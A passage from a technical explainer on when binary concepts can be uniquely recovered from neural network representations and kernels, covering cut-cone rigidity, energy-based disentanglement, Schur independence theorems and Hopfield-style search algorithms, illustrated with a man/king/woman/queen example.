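| Memberships | 6 | 7 |

Penalising the number of concepts gives a tie, penalising their total weight favours the shared concept, and penalising the total number of memberships favours the pairs. A penalty on the number of items per concept would favour the pairs even if all three similarities were equal.

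With noisy data, a penalty on the number of concepts can't rule out the pairwise fit if the method requires an exact fit. A set of 44 concepts has only 44 weights to adjust, so for almost any table of 45 unrelated values, no such set fits exactly. The penalty becomes useful only when the method allows some error in order to use fewer concepts.

### When the splits are unique

Mathematicians also study this problem in terms of distances. A split defines a table of distances, with a 1 for each pair of items it separates and a 0 for every other pair. Deza and Laurent call this table a cut metric, and the set of all sums of cut metrics with non-negative weights is the *cut cone*. The squared distances that orthogonal concepts produce are exactly these sums, so such concepts can fit a table of squared distances perfectly only if the table lies in the cone. Testing whether an arbitrary table lies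 in the cone is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large tables.

A table in the cone is *rigid* if only one set of weighted splits produces it. A table of three items is always rigid, because there are three splits and three distances. The split that separates a from b and c, for example, must have weight half of d(a, b) + d(a, c) − d(b, c), where d is the squared distance. With four or more items, there are more splits than distances (7 to 6 for four items, 511 to 45 for ten), so a table in the interior of the cone always has more than one decomposition into splits. Any rigid table of that size lies on the cone's boundary, on a face whose cut metrics are linearly independent. Deza and Laurent call this a simplicial face.

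Equalities between distances can prove that a table is rigid. If d(i, k) = d(i, j) + d(j, k), no split in the solution can separate j from both i and k, because it would add twice its weight to the right-hand side and nothing to the left. In the original example, with weights of 4 and 1, the squared distance between man and queen is 5, which equals 4 + 1 through king and 1 + 4 through woman. The same holds for king and woman through man or queen. These equalities rule out all four single-item splits and {man, queen}, so "royal" and "female" are the only exact solution and no penalty is needed. Four equidistant items satisfy no such equality, since the distance between any two is 1 and the sum through a third is 2.

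Deza and Laurent prove that distances along a tree are rigid for any branch lengths, as long as every branching point is one of the items. They prove the same for distances around a single cycle. If four or more items are all the same distance apart, their distances are not rigid.

The condition on branching points suggests that adding a well-chosen item can resolve the ambiguity, so that the solution no longer depends on the penalty. Four equidistant items are the tips of a star whose centre is missing. A fifth item at squared distance 1/2 from each of them fills the centre, and because it lies between every two of the others, only single-item concepts remain possible. If the fifth item is instead at squared distance 1/2 from a, b and c and 3/2 from d, the only exact solution extends the three balanced splits.

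Restricting the weights can also reduce the number of solutions. If every weight must be a whole multiple of 1/2, four equidistant items at squared distance 1 have exactly two solutions, the single-item concepts and the balanced splits. With five or more items, only the single-item concepts remain. Deza and Laurent cite a general rule by Deza that if the common squared distance is 2t times the smallest allowed weight, the solution is unique for t² + t + 3 or more items. For weights in multiples of 1/4, t is 2 and the rule requires nine items, which is why the seven balanced splits could still produce the distances among eight items.

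Measured distances almost never satisfy equalities exactly, but a small violation creates only a small ambiguity. Suppose the true weights are 4 for "royal", 1 for "female" and 0.1 for {man, queen}. An alternative solution can move at most 0.1 from each of these three concepts to single-item concepts, so the weight of "royal" is between 3.9 and 4.

### Non-negative activity and energy

A requirement on individual neurons, instead of a penalty on S, can determine which concepts are chosen. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, James Whittington and colleagues assume that neurons' activity cannot be negative, as is true of firing rates in the brain, and that the network keeps its energy (the average squared length of the activity vector) low. They study when each neuron will respond to only one factor, which can be a yes-or-no concept or a continuous quantity.

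Suppose two yes-or-no factors, e₁ and e₂, take the values −1 and 1, and all four combinations are equally common, so they form the corners of a square. A neuron for the first factor needs a constant of 1 to stay non-negative, so its activity is e₁ + 1, which is 0 or 2 and has a mean square of 2. Two such neurons, one for each factor, use 4 units of energy. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives neurons that mix the factors, such as (e₁ + e₂)/√2. This neuron needs a constant of √2, so its activity is 0, √2, √2 or 2√2, with a mean square of 3. The mixed pair therefore uses 6 units, although the distances and the centred kernel are the same.

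The general theorem assumes independent factors with mean 0, equal variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The activity z must be a linear function of them, z = Me + b, and its total variance C is fixed so that the network cannot save energy by falling silent. With the smallest possible constants b, the energy is

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

where the sum runs over all neurons j and all ordered pairs of different factors k and l. The sum is zero, and the energy lowest, only when no neuron responds to more than one factor. Independence matters because all the factors can then push a mixed neuron towards its minimum at once, so its constant has to cover them all.

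A second theorem drops the fixed variance. The network instead receives mixtures of the factors and has to reconstruct them through output weights of a fixed total size. The theorem requires the factors to enter the mixtures along perpendicular directions of equal length.

The published proof of this second theorem contained an error, and a corrected version adds the assumption that activity is linear in the factors. The theorem is false without that assumption. In the counterexample, two neurons carry the positive and negative parts of (e₁ + e₂)/√2, and two more do the same for (e₁ − e₂)/√2. All four neurons mix the factors, but none needs an added constant. For factors spread evenly between −1 and 1, they use half the energy of the best linear solution. With yes-or-no factors, each neuron would be active for only one of the four combinations, much like a single-item concept.

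The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental. Simulated networks with six independent factors learned separate neurons for them when activity was non-negative and the training penalised both activity and weights. In shallow networks, removing any of these constraints led to neurons that responded to more than one factor. A sparsity penalty on activity did not separate the factors. When each item belonged to just one of six categories, both the sparsity penalty and the other constraints separated the categories. Whittington and colleagues prove that when categories are equally common, no neuron in the lowest-energy code responds to more than one.

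The four equidistant items fit this last case. If each concept direction belongs to one neuron, the average energy is the sum of each concept's weight times the share of items that have it. The four single-item concepts have an average energy of 4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2, and the three balanced splits have 3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, so a penalty on energy favours the single-item concepts here. The balanced splits are not independent factors, because an item's values on two of them determine its value on the third.

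Full independence is more than the theory needs. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derive an exact condition for linear networks that reconstruct the factors themselves while keeping activity and weights small. Let s̄ be the factors after subtracting their means, with signs chosen so that each factor's minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The factors get separate neurons if every way w of mixing two or more of them satisfies

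(min w·s̄)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)²

The minima are over items, the first sum is over ordered pairs of different factors, and angle brackets mean an average over items. The left side reflects the constant that a mixed neuron needs, adjusted for correlations between the factors, and the right side reflects the constants that separate neurons need.

The condition depends mostly on whether extreme values occur together. With man, king, woman and queen, "royal" and "female" occur in all four combinations and the condition holds. Without queen it fails, because a neuron that is active only for man mixes both concepts with little penalty. Dorrell and colleagues state a simpler sufficient condition in terms of pairs of factors, but the balanced splits show that checking pairs is not enough. Any two of the three splits occur in all four combinations, but all three together occur in only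 four of the eight possible combinations, and an equal mixture of them violates the inequality.

Dorrell and colleagues also tested the idea in a nonlinear network trained on images with a single lit pixel. The network had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and the pixel's position within that region. When the two answers were independent, separate neurons encoded them. Removing combinations of extreme values made neurons mix the two answers much more than adding correlations that created the same statistical dependence but kept those combinations.

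The condition changes again when concept directions are not orthogonal. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) extend it to arbitrary linear mixtures and find that overlap between directions can switch the best network from separating factors to mixing them, or the reverse. They also prove that, for a class of networks with non-negative activity, the optimal kernel determines the responses of individual neurons if those responses differ enough from one another. This is possible because most rotations of the activation space would make some activity negative.

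## When the concepts are uniquely determined: theorems from 2013 to 2026

A method needs no penalty if only one set of concepts fits the data exactly. For man, king, woman and queen, this uniqueness follows from equalities between distances. But measured distances rarely satisfy such equalities in an obvious way, and nobody can search for them by hand among hundreds of items. Several theorems give more general conditions for uniqueness and show that randomly chosen concepts usually meet them.

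### Binary columns in the span of the activations

In the model X = W Sᵀ, each neuron's list of activities across the items is a weighted sum of the columns of S, which represent the concepts. If the concept directions are linearly independent, these lists span the same space as the columns of S. Finding the concepts then means finding the vectors of zeros and ones in that space, which are corners of a cube with one dimension per item.

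Slawski, Hein and Lutsik (*Matrix factorization with Binary Components*, 2014) used this idea to separate the cell types in blood samples by their DNA methylation, a chemical mark that is present or absent at each site. Each observed list is a weighted sum of binary columns, where the weights are the proportions of the cell types in the sample and so add up to 1. The set of all sums with weights that add up to 1 is the affine span of the columns.

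The affine span of r independent columns has r − 1 dimensions, so the values of some r − 1 items determine the values of all the others. At a corner of the cube, each of those r − 1 values is 0 or 1, so the span contains at most 2^(r−1) corners, however many items there are. The algorithm tries each of the 2^(r−1) combinations, computes the remaining values and keeps the combinations for which every value is 0 or 1. Its running time is proportional to the number of items but roughly doubles with each extra concept. A network's weights need not add up to 1, so for a network the algorithm has to start from r items and 2^r combinations.

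For the four words, "royal" is (0, 1, 0, 1) and "female" is (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding a times "royal" to b times "female" gives (0, a, b, a + b). Each entry of a concept must be 0 or 1, so the entries for king and woman limit a and b to 0 or 1, and the entry for queen rules out a = b = 1. Apart from the zero vector, only "royal" and "female" remain. Without queen, the concept {king, woman} would also qualify and could replace either of them.

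The solution is unique exactly when the span contains no corners besides the concepts. Slawski and colleagues prove that this holds for weights that add up to 1 if, for every concept, some item has that concept and no other. Man, king and woman meet this condition, but when the weights are free they leave the concepts ambiguous, because the span then also contains the corner {king, woman}.

Random concepts are also unlikely to produce an extra corner. If each item has each concept with probability 1/2, independently, the chance of one shrinks exponentially with the number of items, even when there are almost as many concepts as items. For example, adding two concepts and subtracting a third can give an extra corner only if the result is 0 or 1 for every item. The result is −1 for an item with only the third concept, 2 for an item with only the first two, and 0 or 1 for the other six of the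 eight equally likely combinations. The probability that it is 0 or 1 for all n items is therefore (3/4)ⁿ, or about 3 in 10 trillion for 100 items.

This kind of counting goes back to the Littlewood-Offord problem of finding how many combinations of zeros and ones can give a weighted sum the same value. For ℓ nonzero weights, the number is at most "ℓ choose ℓ/2", with ℓ/2 rounded down. In the algorithm, the value of each remaining item depends on such a sum and has to be 0 or 1. With 21 concepts there are 20 weights, so at most 2 × 184,756 of the 1,048,576 candidates, or 35%, can pass.

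Checking one more item therefore removes at least 65% of the candidates if none of its weights is zero. Slawski and colleagues found that it usually removes more, so their faster version checks items one at a time and discards candidates along the way. They could handle 80 concepts with integer programming, which avoids listing all the candidates. A full list for 80 concepts would have about 10²⁴ entries.

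### A method that tolerates noise

Jaffe, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Binary Latent Variable Models*, call a concept matrix *rigid* if the only binary weighted sums of its columns are the columns themselves and zero. This is the uniqueness condition for free weights. It holds, for example, if for every concept some item has only that concept, and for every pair of concepts some item has only that pair. For the concepts "royal" and "female", king has only the first, woman has only the second, and queen has both.

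Their method looks for a readout, a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, that equals 0 or 1 for every item. Such a readout y equals its own square, so for every neuron, the average of y² times the neuron's activity equals the average of y times that activity. These averages depend only on the average products of two and of three neurons' activities. After a suitable rescaling, solving these equations means finding the eigenvectors of a tensor, here a three-dimensional table with r entries along each side. A concept that applies to a fraction p of the items gives an eigenvalue of 1/√p, which is 2 when p is a quarter.

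Most of the eigenvectors are spurious, so the program keeps only those whose readouts are binary. A typical tensor of this size can have up to 2^r − 1 eigenvectors. The running time is again exponential in the number of concepts. On a standard PC, the method took less than ten minutes for 12 concepts.

In return, the method can handle noise. If every neuron has independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, the program can subtract the noise's expected contribution from the averages. At any noise level, the error in the estimated concept directions then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items. The algorithm of Slawski and colleagues has no such guarantee, partly because it builds its candidates from only as many items as there are concepts.

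Both methods start from activations, but an exact kernel would work equally well because it determines the activations up to a rotation. The rotation changes W but not S.

### Concepts as corners of a set of kernels

Kueng and Tropp (2021), in *Binary Component Decomposition Part I*, found conditions under which a computer can recover the concepts without exponential time. They write each concept as a *sign vector*, with 1 for the items that have it and −1 for the others. For the four words, this moves the origin to the centre of the rectangle and halves both directions, so the weights fall from 4 and 1 to 1 and 1/4. Every word now has a similarity of 1.25 to itself. Dividing the kernel by 1.25 gives

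A = 0.8 s₁s₁ᵀ + 0.2 s₂s₂ᵀ

where s₁ is the sign vector for "royal" and s₂ the one for "female". A is a *correlation matrix*, which means that it is symmetric and has ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. The correlation matrices of a given size form a convex set. Every matrix ssᵀ made from a sign vector is a corner of this set, and A is a weighted average of two corners.

The weighted averages of such corners fill only part of the set of correlation matrices. This part is a bounded relative of the cut cone, and testing whether a matrix belongs to it is again computationally hard. Kueng and Tropp avoid this difficulty by working with the whole set, over which a semidefinite program, a standard form of convex optimisation, can maximise any linear function.

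A point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the three corners in only one way. The same is true of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of dimensions. If the concepts' corners form a simplex that is a face of the set of correlation matrices, no other concepts can produce the kernel.

Whether the simplex is a face depends on products of pairs of concepts. Multiplying two sign vectors entry by entry gives 1 where the concepts agree and −1 where they differ. For "royal" and "female", the product separates {man, queen} from {king, woman}. The concepts are *Schur independent* if the vector of ones and the products of all pairs are linearly independent. Monique Laurent and Svatopluk Poljak proved in 1996 that Schur independence is enough to make the simplex a face, and Kueng and Tropp proved that it is also necessary.

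The reason that products matter is fairly simple. Let S now contain the sign vectors as columns. Any correlation matrix whose columns lie in the span of these sign vectors has the form S B Sᵀ for some symmetric matrix B. Its diagonal entries must all be 1, which means that

(trace B − 1) **1** + 2 Σ Bₖₗ (sₖ ⊙ sₗ) = 0

where **1** is the vector of ones, ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication and the sum runs over pairs with k < l. If the concepts are Schur independent, every coefficient in this equation must be zero. B then has no entries off the diagonal, and the only thing left to vary is the weights of the original concepts.

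### Finding one concept and removing it

The algorithm draws a random vector g and searches the face that contains A for the matrix M that maximises gᵀMg. At a corner ssᵀ, gᵀMg equals the square of the inner product of g and s. Different corners almost surely give different values, so the maximum lies at a single corner, from which the algorithm can read a concept.

To remove that concept, the program starts at the corner and moves in a straight line through A until going further would create a negative eigenvalue. It stops on the opposite side of the simplex, where the concept has no weight. If the program finds "royal" first, it stops at 5A − 4s₁s₁ᵀ, which equals s₂s₂ᵀ, so only "female" remains. With more concepts, it repeats the two steps until one concept is left. It then solves a linear system for the weights.

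MAPCLUS also worked on one concept at a time, but an early mistake could affect everything after it. Here each concept is certain to belong to the solution, provided the kernel is exact and the concepts are Schur independent. The program can test for Schur independence as it finds concepts and report a failure instead of returning a wrong answer. The test is fast and also works on concepts from any other method. If those concepts reproduce the kernel exactly with positive weights and pass the test, there is no other solution.

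### Concept directions at other angles

*Binary Component Decomposition Part II* (Kueng and Tropp, 2019) allows concept directions that are not orthogonal, as long as they are linearly independent. A semidefinite program uses the activations to construct a new kernel with the same concepts but orthogonal directions. Each concept's weight in the new kernel is proportional to the length of its original direction. The algorithm from Part I can then find the concepts.

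The result depends only on the space that the concepts span, and the columns of an ordinary kernel span this space too. When the directions for "royal" and "female" met at 60 degrees, no set of orthogonal concepts could reproduce the distances. But the kernel's columns still span the same space, so "royal" and "female" are still the only two binary vectors in it. Finding concepts in exact data therefore doesn't require orthogonality.

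Uniqueness is a weaker guarantee when the directions need not be orthogonal, because any n linearly independent sign vectors can reproduce the data for n items if the method can freely choose their directions. The theorem therefore rules out only alternative solutions with the same, smallest possible number of concepts, so the method still relies on a preference for few concepts. When the directions are orthogonal, Schur independence rules out alternatives with any number of concepts.

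### How many items are enough

For r concepts, Schur independence requires 1 + r(r − 1)/2 vectors to be linearly independent. Each vector has one entry per item, so there must be at least that many items. In *Linear Independence of Random Boolean Tensor Powers at the Dimension Threshold* (September 2026), Luh proved that this many items is also enough for random concepts. If each item has each concept independently with probability 1/2, the concepts are Schur independent with probability approaching 1 as r grows. This settled a question that Pierre Baldi and Roman Vershynin asked in 2018.

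With 1,000 items, the condition can hold for 45 concepts, which need 991 items, but not for 46, which need 1,036. By an earlier bound, the probability of failure with r concepts and n items is at most r² exp(−n/r²). For 45 concepts, this bound falls below 1% only with almost 25,000 items.

Schur independence fails when some quadratic function of an item's signs is zero for every item. Luh's proof adds the items one at a time and tracks which quadratic functions remain possible. A counting argument handles all but the last roughly log r items. For those, the proof uses a later result that builds on the Littlewood-Offord result and shows that the remaining functions are rarely zero for a new random item.

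The theorem bounds the probability of failure by a power of log r divided by √r, times an unspecified constant, and the bound applies only when r is large enough. It therefore does not give an actual probability for 45 concepts. Luh conjectures that the true probability of failure at the threshold is far smaller, roughly 2^(−r).

With a 46th concept, the condition fails and the fast algorithm loses its guarantee, but the solution is almost certainly still unique. The remaining difficulty is finding the concepts in a reasonable time. In any exact solution with positive weights, every concept lies in the space spanned by the kernel's columns. A vector in this space is determined by its values on 46 suitable items, so there are at most 2⁴⁶ candidates, or about 7 × 10¹³. A candidate that mixes several true concepts has at most a 3/4 probability of taking an allowed value on each further random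 item. With 954 further items, the expected number of false candidates with allowed values on all of them is less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

### What centring removes

The four equidistant items seem to contradict these results. Three concepts need 1 + 3 = 4 items, so there are enough. The balanced splits are also Schur independent, because the product of any two is the third, up to sign, and the three splits and the vector of ones are linearly independent. But the single-item concepts fit the same distances.

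The explanation is that the theorem assumes an uncentred kernel of sign vectors. If T is the total weight of the concepts and d the squared distance between two items, the corresponding entry of this kernel is T/4 − d/2. The two explanations have different total weights and therefore different kernels:

| | Total weight | Item with itself | Two different items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced splits | 1.5 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
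| Single-item concepts | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The kernels differ by 1/8 in every entry. Centring removes this constant difference, so the centred kernels are identical. Without centring, the balanced splits are the only solution for the first kernel.

Centring loses only one number here, the total weight. Kueng and Tropp prove that the centred kernel determines the uncentred one if the total weight is known. In the example, a total weight of 1.5 gives the balanced splits and a total weight of 2 gives the single-item concepts. Penalising the total weight amounts to assuming that it is as small as possible.

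If the total weight is unknown, the solution is still unique if the concepts and the vector of ones are together Schur independent. Kueng and Tropp require the same condition for concepts written as zeros and ones. Multiplying a concept by the vector of ones gives the concept itself, so the concepts must now be linearly independent of the products of pairs of concepts. The balanced splits don't meet this condition because each is such a product.

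The stricter condition needs at least 1 + r(r + 1)/2 items. Luh's theorem also covers this case, with r + 1 in place of r, because flipping the signs of all the vectors, including the vector of ones, at the same random set of items makes the vector of ones random without changing the product of any two vectors.

| Concepts | Items needed, uncentred | Items needed, centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
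| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 10 | 46 | 56 |
| 44 | 947 | 991 |
| 45 | 991 | 1,036 |
| 46 | 1,036 | 1,082 |

Centring therefore lowers the maximum number of concepts by one, so 1,000 items are enough for 44 instead of 45. The last column usually applies to real networks, because their representations tend to share a common vector that only centring removes. The four words are just enough for two concepts, and "royal" and "female" pass the stricter test.

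### Noise, rare concepts and cost

The fast algorithms need exact data. Even slight noise in every activation usually makes the kernel's columns span the whole space, so the span no longer rules out any concept. Kueng and Tropp can handle some large errors by first applying an existing method. Under certain assumptions about the data, it can remove arbitrary errors from a limited share of the activations or discard neurons that carry only noise. They leave small Gaussian noise in every activation as an open problem. The method of Jaffe and colleagues allows for such noise, but its exponential running time limits it to a few concepts.

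Noise would matter less if the products of pairs were far from linearly dependent. Luh proves that they are linearly independent but leaves open whether they are well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the result.

The assumption that each concept applies to half the items also fits interpretability research poorly, because researchers usually expect most concepts to be rare. If each concept applies to 1% of 1,000 items, independently of the others, two concepts share 0.1 items on average, and about 90% of pairs share none. When two concepts written as columns of zeros and ones share no items, their product is a column of zeros, so a single such pair violates the stricter condition.

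Rare concepts can still be uniquely determined. Suppose no item has more than one concept, some item has none, and the concepts' directions are orthogonal. The items then form a star with its centre present, and the distances in such a star are rigid, meaning that only one set of concepts can produce them. Without orthogonality, the union of two concepts that never occur together is also binary and could replace either of them. Slawski and colleagues report simulations in which random concepts remained unique when the probability of an item having a concept was not 1/2, as long as it was not too close to 0 or 1.

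Semidefinite programming limits the number of items as well. In 2021, Kueng and Tropp could handle kernels with items in the low thousands using a general-purpose solver. They expected specialised solvers to handle somewhat larger problems, but storing the kernel would still be an obstacle. The number of items needed grows with the square of the number of concepts, so 450 concepts would need just over 100,000 items and a kernel with about ten billion entries.

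## Binary factorisation of neural representations, 2024

The exact algorithms for finding concepts can handle only a little noise or a few concepts, and real networks probably have a lot of both. In *Unsupervised Learning of Categorical Structure*, Alleman and Fusi present two simple algorithms for the same problem and apply them to simulated data and word embeddings. They conclude that it "sort of is" possible to detect that a representation combines abstract categories and to recover those categories.

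### Abstract categories in the brain

Part of the motive comes from neuroscience, where *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) describes finding structure in seemingly disorganised activity as a major challenge. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) reports one such structure. Neural populations often encode task-relevant variables in approximately orthogonal subspaces, and researchers have observed this in several brain areas and species. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* (Lindsey and Issa, 2023) reports a related trend in monkeys, whose visual regions increasingly separated an object's identity from its pose and background at higher levels of the hierarchy.

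In a talk abstract, Fusi describes a test for abstraction that uses a decoder, a simple classifier that reads a variable from neural activity. The decoder is trained on some task conditions and tested on others. By this test, neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus represented several variables abstractly at the same time, and so did simulated networks.

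The words man, king, woman and queen illustrate what the test measures. A decoder for "royal" learns from man and king alone and puts its boundary halfway between them. If the directions for "royal" and "female" are orthogonal, the decoder also classifies woman and queen correctly. If the directions are 60 degrees apart and the one for "royal" is twice as long, "royal" still passes but "female" fails. A decoder for "female" that learns from man and woman scores man 0 and woman 1, so its boundary is at 0.5. King also scores 1 because the two directions overlap, so the decoder classifies king as female.

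Four equidistant items fail the test for every variable, because any item outside the training pair is equally far from both training items and so lies on the boundary. A decoder trained on all four items could still separate them in any way. Being able to decode a variable is therefore much weaker evidence of abstraction than decoding it in new conditions.

A drawback of the test is that the researcher has to name the variable first. With eight task conditions, the researcher could try all 35 ways of splitting them into two groups of four. But there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to split 100 words into two groups of any size, and a factorisation has to find the right ones without labels.

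The test can also miss concepts that a factorisation could find. Three orthogonal concepts with balanced splits explain the four equidistant items exactly, but a decoder that learns one of these concepts from two items fails on the other two. No two items differ on that concept alone, so the two training items don't determine which difference matters.

In neuroscience, "categorical" can also describe neurons instead of items. Posani, Wang and colleagues, in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, use the word for neurons that form functionally distinct populations. They analysed more than 14,000 units from 43 cortical regions and found that whether neurons form such populations depends on scale, and that they do across the cortex as a whole. A kernel can't be used to test this because it contains no information about single neurons. Alleman and Fusi look for categories of items, which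 can exist whether or not the neurons form groups.

### What the equation allows

Some facts about the problem follow directly from the equation X = W Sᵀ.

With one concept per item, a factorisation always exists (S is the identity matrix and W equals X), so an exact fit is informative only if there are far fewer concepts than items.

The number of concepts also has a lower limit. With r concepts there are only 2^r combinations, and items with the same combination must have identical representations. A network therefore needs at least 10 concepts to give 1,000 items different representations, and 10 would be enough only if the items used nearly all 1,024 combinations.

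For a given S, least squares gives the best W. The squared error that remains is

trace(K) − trace(P_S K)

where the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries and P_S is the matrix that projects any list of values, one per item, onto the space spanned by the columns of S. W has disappeared from the formula, and the activations matter only through K. A method that tries to rebuild the activations can therefore search for the concepts using the kernel alone, provided it puts no restrictions on W.

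*Constrained Low-rank Matrix Estimation* (2017) gives a probabilistic counterpart. It starts from a matrix that is the product of a factor with Gaussian entries and a factor with entries of −1 or 1. Averaging over the Gaussian factor leaves a quadratic function of the binary factor. The same function governs a Hopfield network, a model of memory in which binary units switch on or off according to weighted sums of one another's states.

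Alleman and Fusi have two algorithms, one for low-rank data and one for full-rank data. The procedures below are reconstructions based on the equation and on related models such as the Hopfield network. They show how such algorithms can work, but their objectives, updates and penalties may differ from Alleman and Fusi's.

### A reconstruction for low-rank data

Data have low rank when they vary in fewer dimensions than there are items. If 45 concepts describe 1,000 items without noise, the centred kernel has at most 45 non-zero eigenvalues. As with the exact algorithms, the task is to find binary vectors in the span of the corresponding eigenvectors.

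A concept can be written as a sign vector s, with entries of 1 and −1. P is the centred kernel with every non-zero eigenvalue replaced by 1. If the concept applies to half the items, it lies in the space exactly when Ps = s. (For other concepts, the space must also include the vector of ones, which adds a trivial solution in which every item has the concept.) The objective is to maximise sᵀPs, which is at most the number of items and reaches that limit only when Ps = s.

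The search starts from a random sign vector and updates one item at a time. For item i, it sums Pᵢⱼsⱼ over all other items j, then sets sᵢ to 1 if the sum is positive and to −1 if it is negative. This is the update rule of a Hopfield network. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) cites the standard result that such updates settle in finite time if the weights are symmetric, as they are in P.

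For the four words with orthogonal concept directions, P is:

| | man | king | woman | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| king | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| woman | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| queen | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose only queen has the concept at the start of the search, so s = (−1, −1, −1, 1). Man's sum is −0.5 × 1 = −0.5, so man stays at −1. King's sum is −0.5 × −1 = 0.5, so king changes to 1. Woman's sum is then −0.5 × 1 = −0.5, so woman stays at −1. Queen's sum is 0.5, so queen stays at 1. The result is {king, queen}, the concept "royal", and further updates don't change it.

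If the search had updated woman before king, woman would have changed instead and the result would have been "female". The rule requires only that man and queen have opposite signs and that king and woman do too. The four sign vectors that satisfy this are "royal", "female" and their negations.

The eigenvalues must be replaced with 1 here because "female" isn't stable under the centred kernel itself. If the search starts from "female", (−1, −1, 1, 1), man's sum is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1.25 = 0.25, so man changes to 1. Queen then changes to −1, and the search ends at {man, woman}, the negation of "royal", because "royal" is the heavier concept.

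*A Federated Many-to-One Hopfield model for associative Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same matrix, P, to recover several sign vectors stored in a Hopfield network from the network's couplings alone. These couplings amount to a kernel in which all concepts have equal weight. The formula for P contains the unknown vectors, but a process called iterative unlearning can approximate P from the couplings. The procedure then uses the structure of P to make starting points that resemble mixtures of the stored vectors, which the network's dynamics have to separate.

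The local search can fail, mainly by stopping at a mixture of concepts. Suppose eight items cover all eight combinations of three concepts. Let s be the majority vote of the concepts, which is 1 for items that have at least two of the three and −1 otherwise. Each concept agrees with s on six of the eight items, and the sum for each item has the same sign as the item's current value, so the search stops at s. The value of sᵀPs is 6, compared with 8 for a true concept. The program can detect this failure by checking whether Ps = s, and can restart from another vector if it does not.

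Random starts will also find the same concepts repeatedly. If each successful run were equally likely to find any of 45 concepts, it would take about 200 successful runs on average to find them all. In practice, far fewer starts may lead to some concepts than to others, and the number of eigenvalues is the only sign that the program has missed one.

Each pass over the items takes roughly one multiplication per item per eigenvector, or about 20,000 multiplications for 1,000 items and 20 concepts. For the exact algorithm of Slawski and colleagues, the largest term in the running time is the number of items times the number of concepts times 2^r, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations for the same data. Their algorithm is guaranteed to find the concepts if the data meet its conditions, but the local search is not.

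If the search finds a full set of concepts, Jaffe and colleagues compute the directions, W, from the readouts that give 0 or 1 for every item. They put these readouts in a matrix and take its pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square.

### A reconstruction for full-rank data

With noise, the centred kernel usually has as many non-zero eigenvalues as it can. For four words it has three. If the program sets all three to 1, every even split satisfies Ps = s, including {man, queen}, even if the third eigenvalue was tiny. One remedy is to discard eigenvalues below a threshold, which works if there is a clear gap between the noise and the weakest concept. Another is to let the size of the similarities count, by choosing concepts and weights that minimise

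‖K − Σ wₖcₖcₖᵀ‖² + λ Σ wₖ

where K is the centred kernel, cₖ is the column for concept k after subtracting its mean, the weights wₖ are non-negative, and the double bars mean the sum of squared entries. This is kernel matching with a penalty on total weight. Apart from the penalty, it differs from additive clustering in matching the diagonal and in centring.

The program can work on one concept at a time, as MAPCLUS does, by subtracting the other concepts' predictions from K. Let A be the sum of the remaining values over all pairs of items that both have the concept, including each item paired with itself. Let L be the squared length of the centred column, which is h(n − h)/n if h of the n items have the concept. If A is positive and there is no penalty, the best weight is A/L², and the concept reduces the squared error by A²/L². The program changes an item's membership whenever that increases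 the reduction.

For the four words, the squared entries of the centred kernel add up to 17. These are the possible values when queen has the concept alone or with one other word:

| Items with the concept | A | L | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.78 |
| king, queen | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| woman, queen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| man, queen | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from {queen}, the program rejects man because adding it would lower the reduction to 0, and adds king because that raises the reduction to 16. It then rejects woman because adding it would give the negation of {man} and lower the reduction to 2.78. The resulting concept, {queen, king}, is "royal", with a weight of 4/1² = 4.

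After subtraction, two words of the same sex have a remaining similarity of 0.25 and two words of different sexes have −0.25. Starting from {queen} again, adding king now lowers the reduction from 0.11 to 0, while adding woman raises it to 1. The program finds "female" with a weight of 1, leaving no error.

The first estimates of the weights are correct because the centred columns for "royal" and "female" are orthogonal. Without queen, the columns would not be orthogonal, and the first estimate for "royal" would be 4.25 because it would include part of the effect of "female". Fitting both weights together gives the correct values, 4 for "royal" and 1 for "female". The program should therefore refit all the weights each time it changes a concept.

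The penalty determines how many concepts remain. It lowers a concept's best weight by λ/(2L²) and removes the concept if the result is not positive. With λ = 0.4, the weights of "royal" and "female" fall to 3.8 and 0.8. If noise had created a concept {man, queen} with a weight of 0.1, the penalty would remove it. With λ above 2, it would remove "female" as well. The right value of λ therefore depends on the noise level, as it did for Lee's criterion in additive clustering.

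This penalty lowers the weights of rare concepts more than those of common ones. Among 1,000 items, L is 250 for a concept that half the items have and 9.9 for one that only ten have. The penalty therefore lowers the rare concept's weight by about 640 times as much. Even without a penalty, the rare concept accounts for only about 1/640 as much of the squared kernel as a common concept of equal weight, so fitting it correctly improves the overall fit only slightly.

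Matching activations instead of kernels reduces this imbalance, because a concept's contribution to the variance of the activations is proportional to L rather than L². The difference between the two concepts falls from a factor of 640 to 25. Heavy concepts also dominate less, with "royal" accounting for 80% of the variance of the four words' activations, compared with 94% of their squared kernel.

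For n items, a pass over one concept takes about n² multiplications, or a million for 1,000 items. That is still a small amount of computation, but it quadruples whenever the number of items doubles.

### A good fit with the wrong concepts

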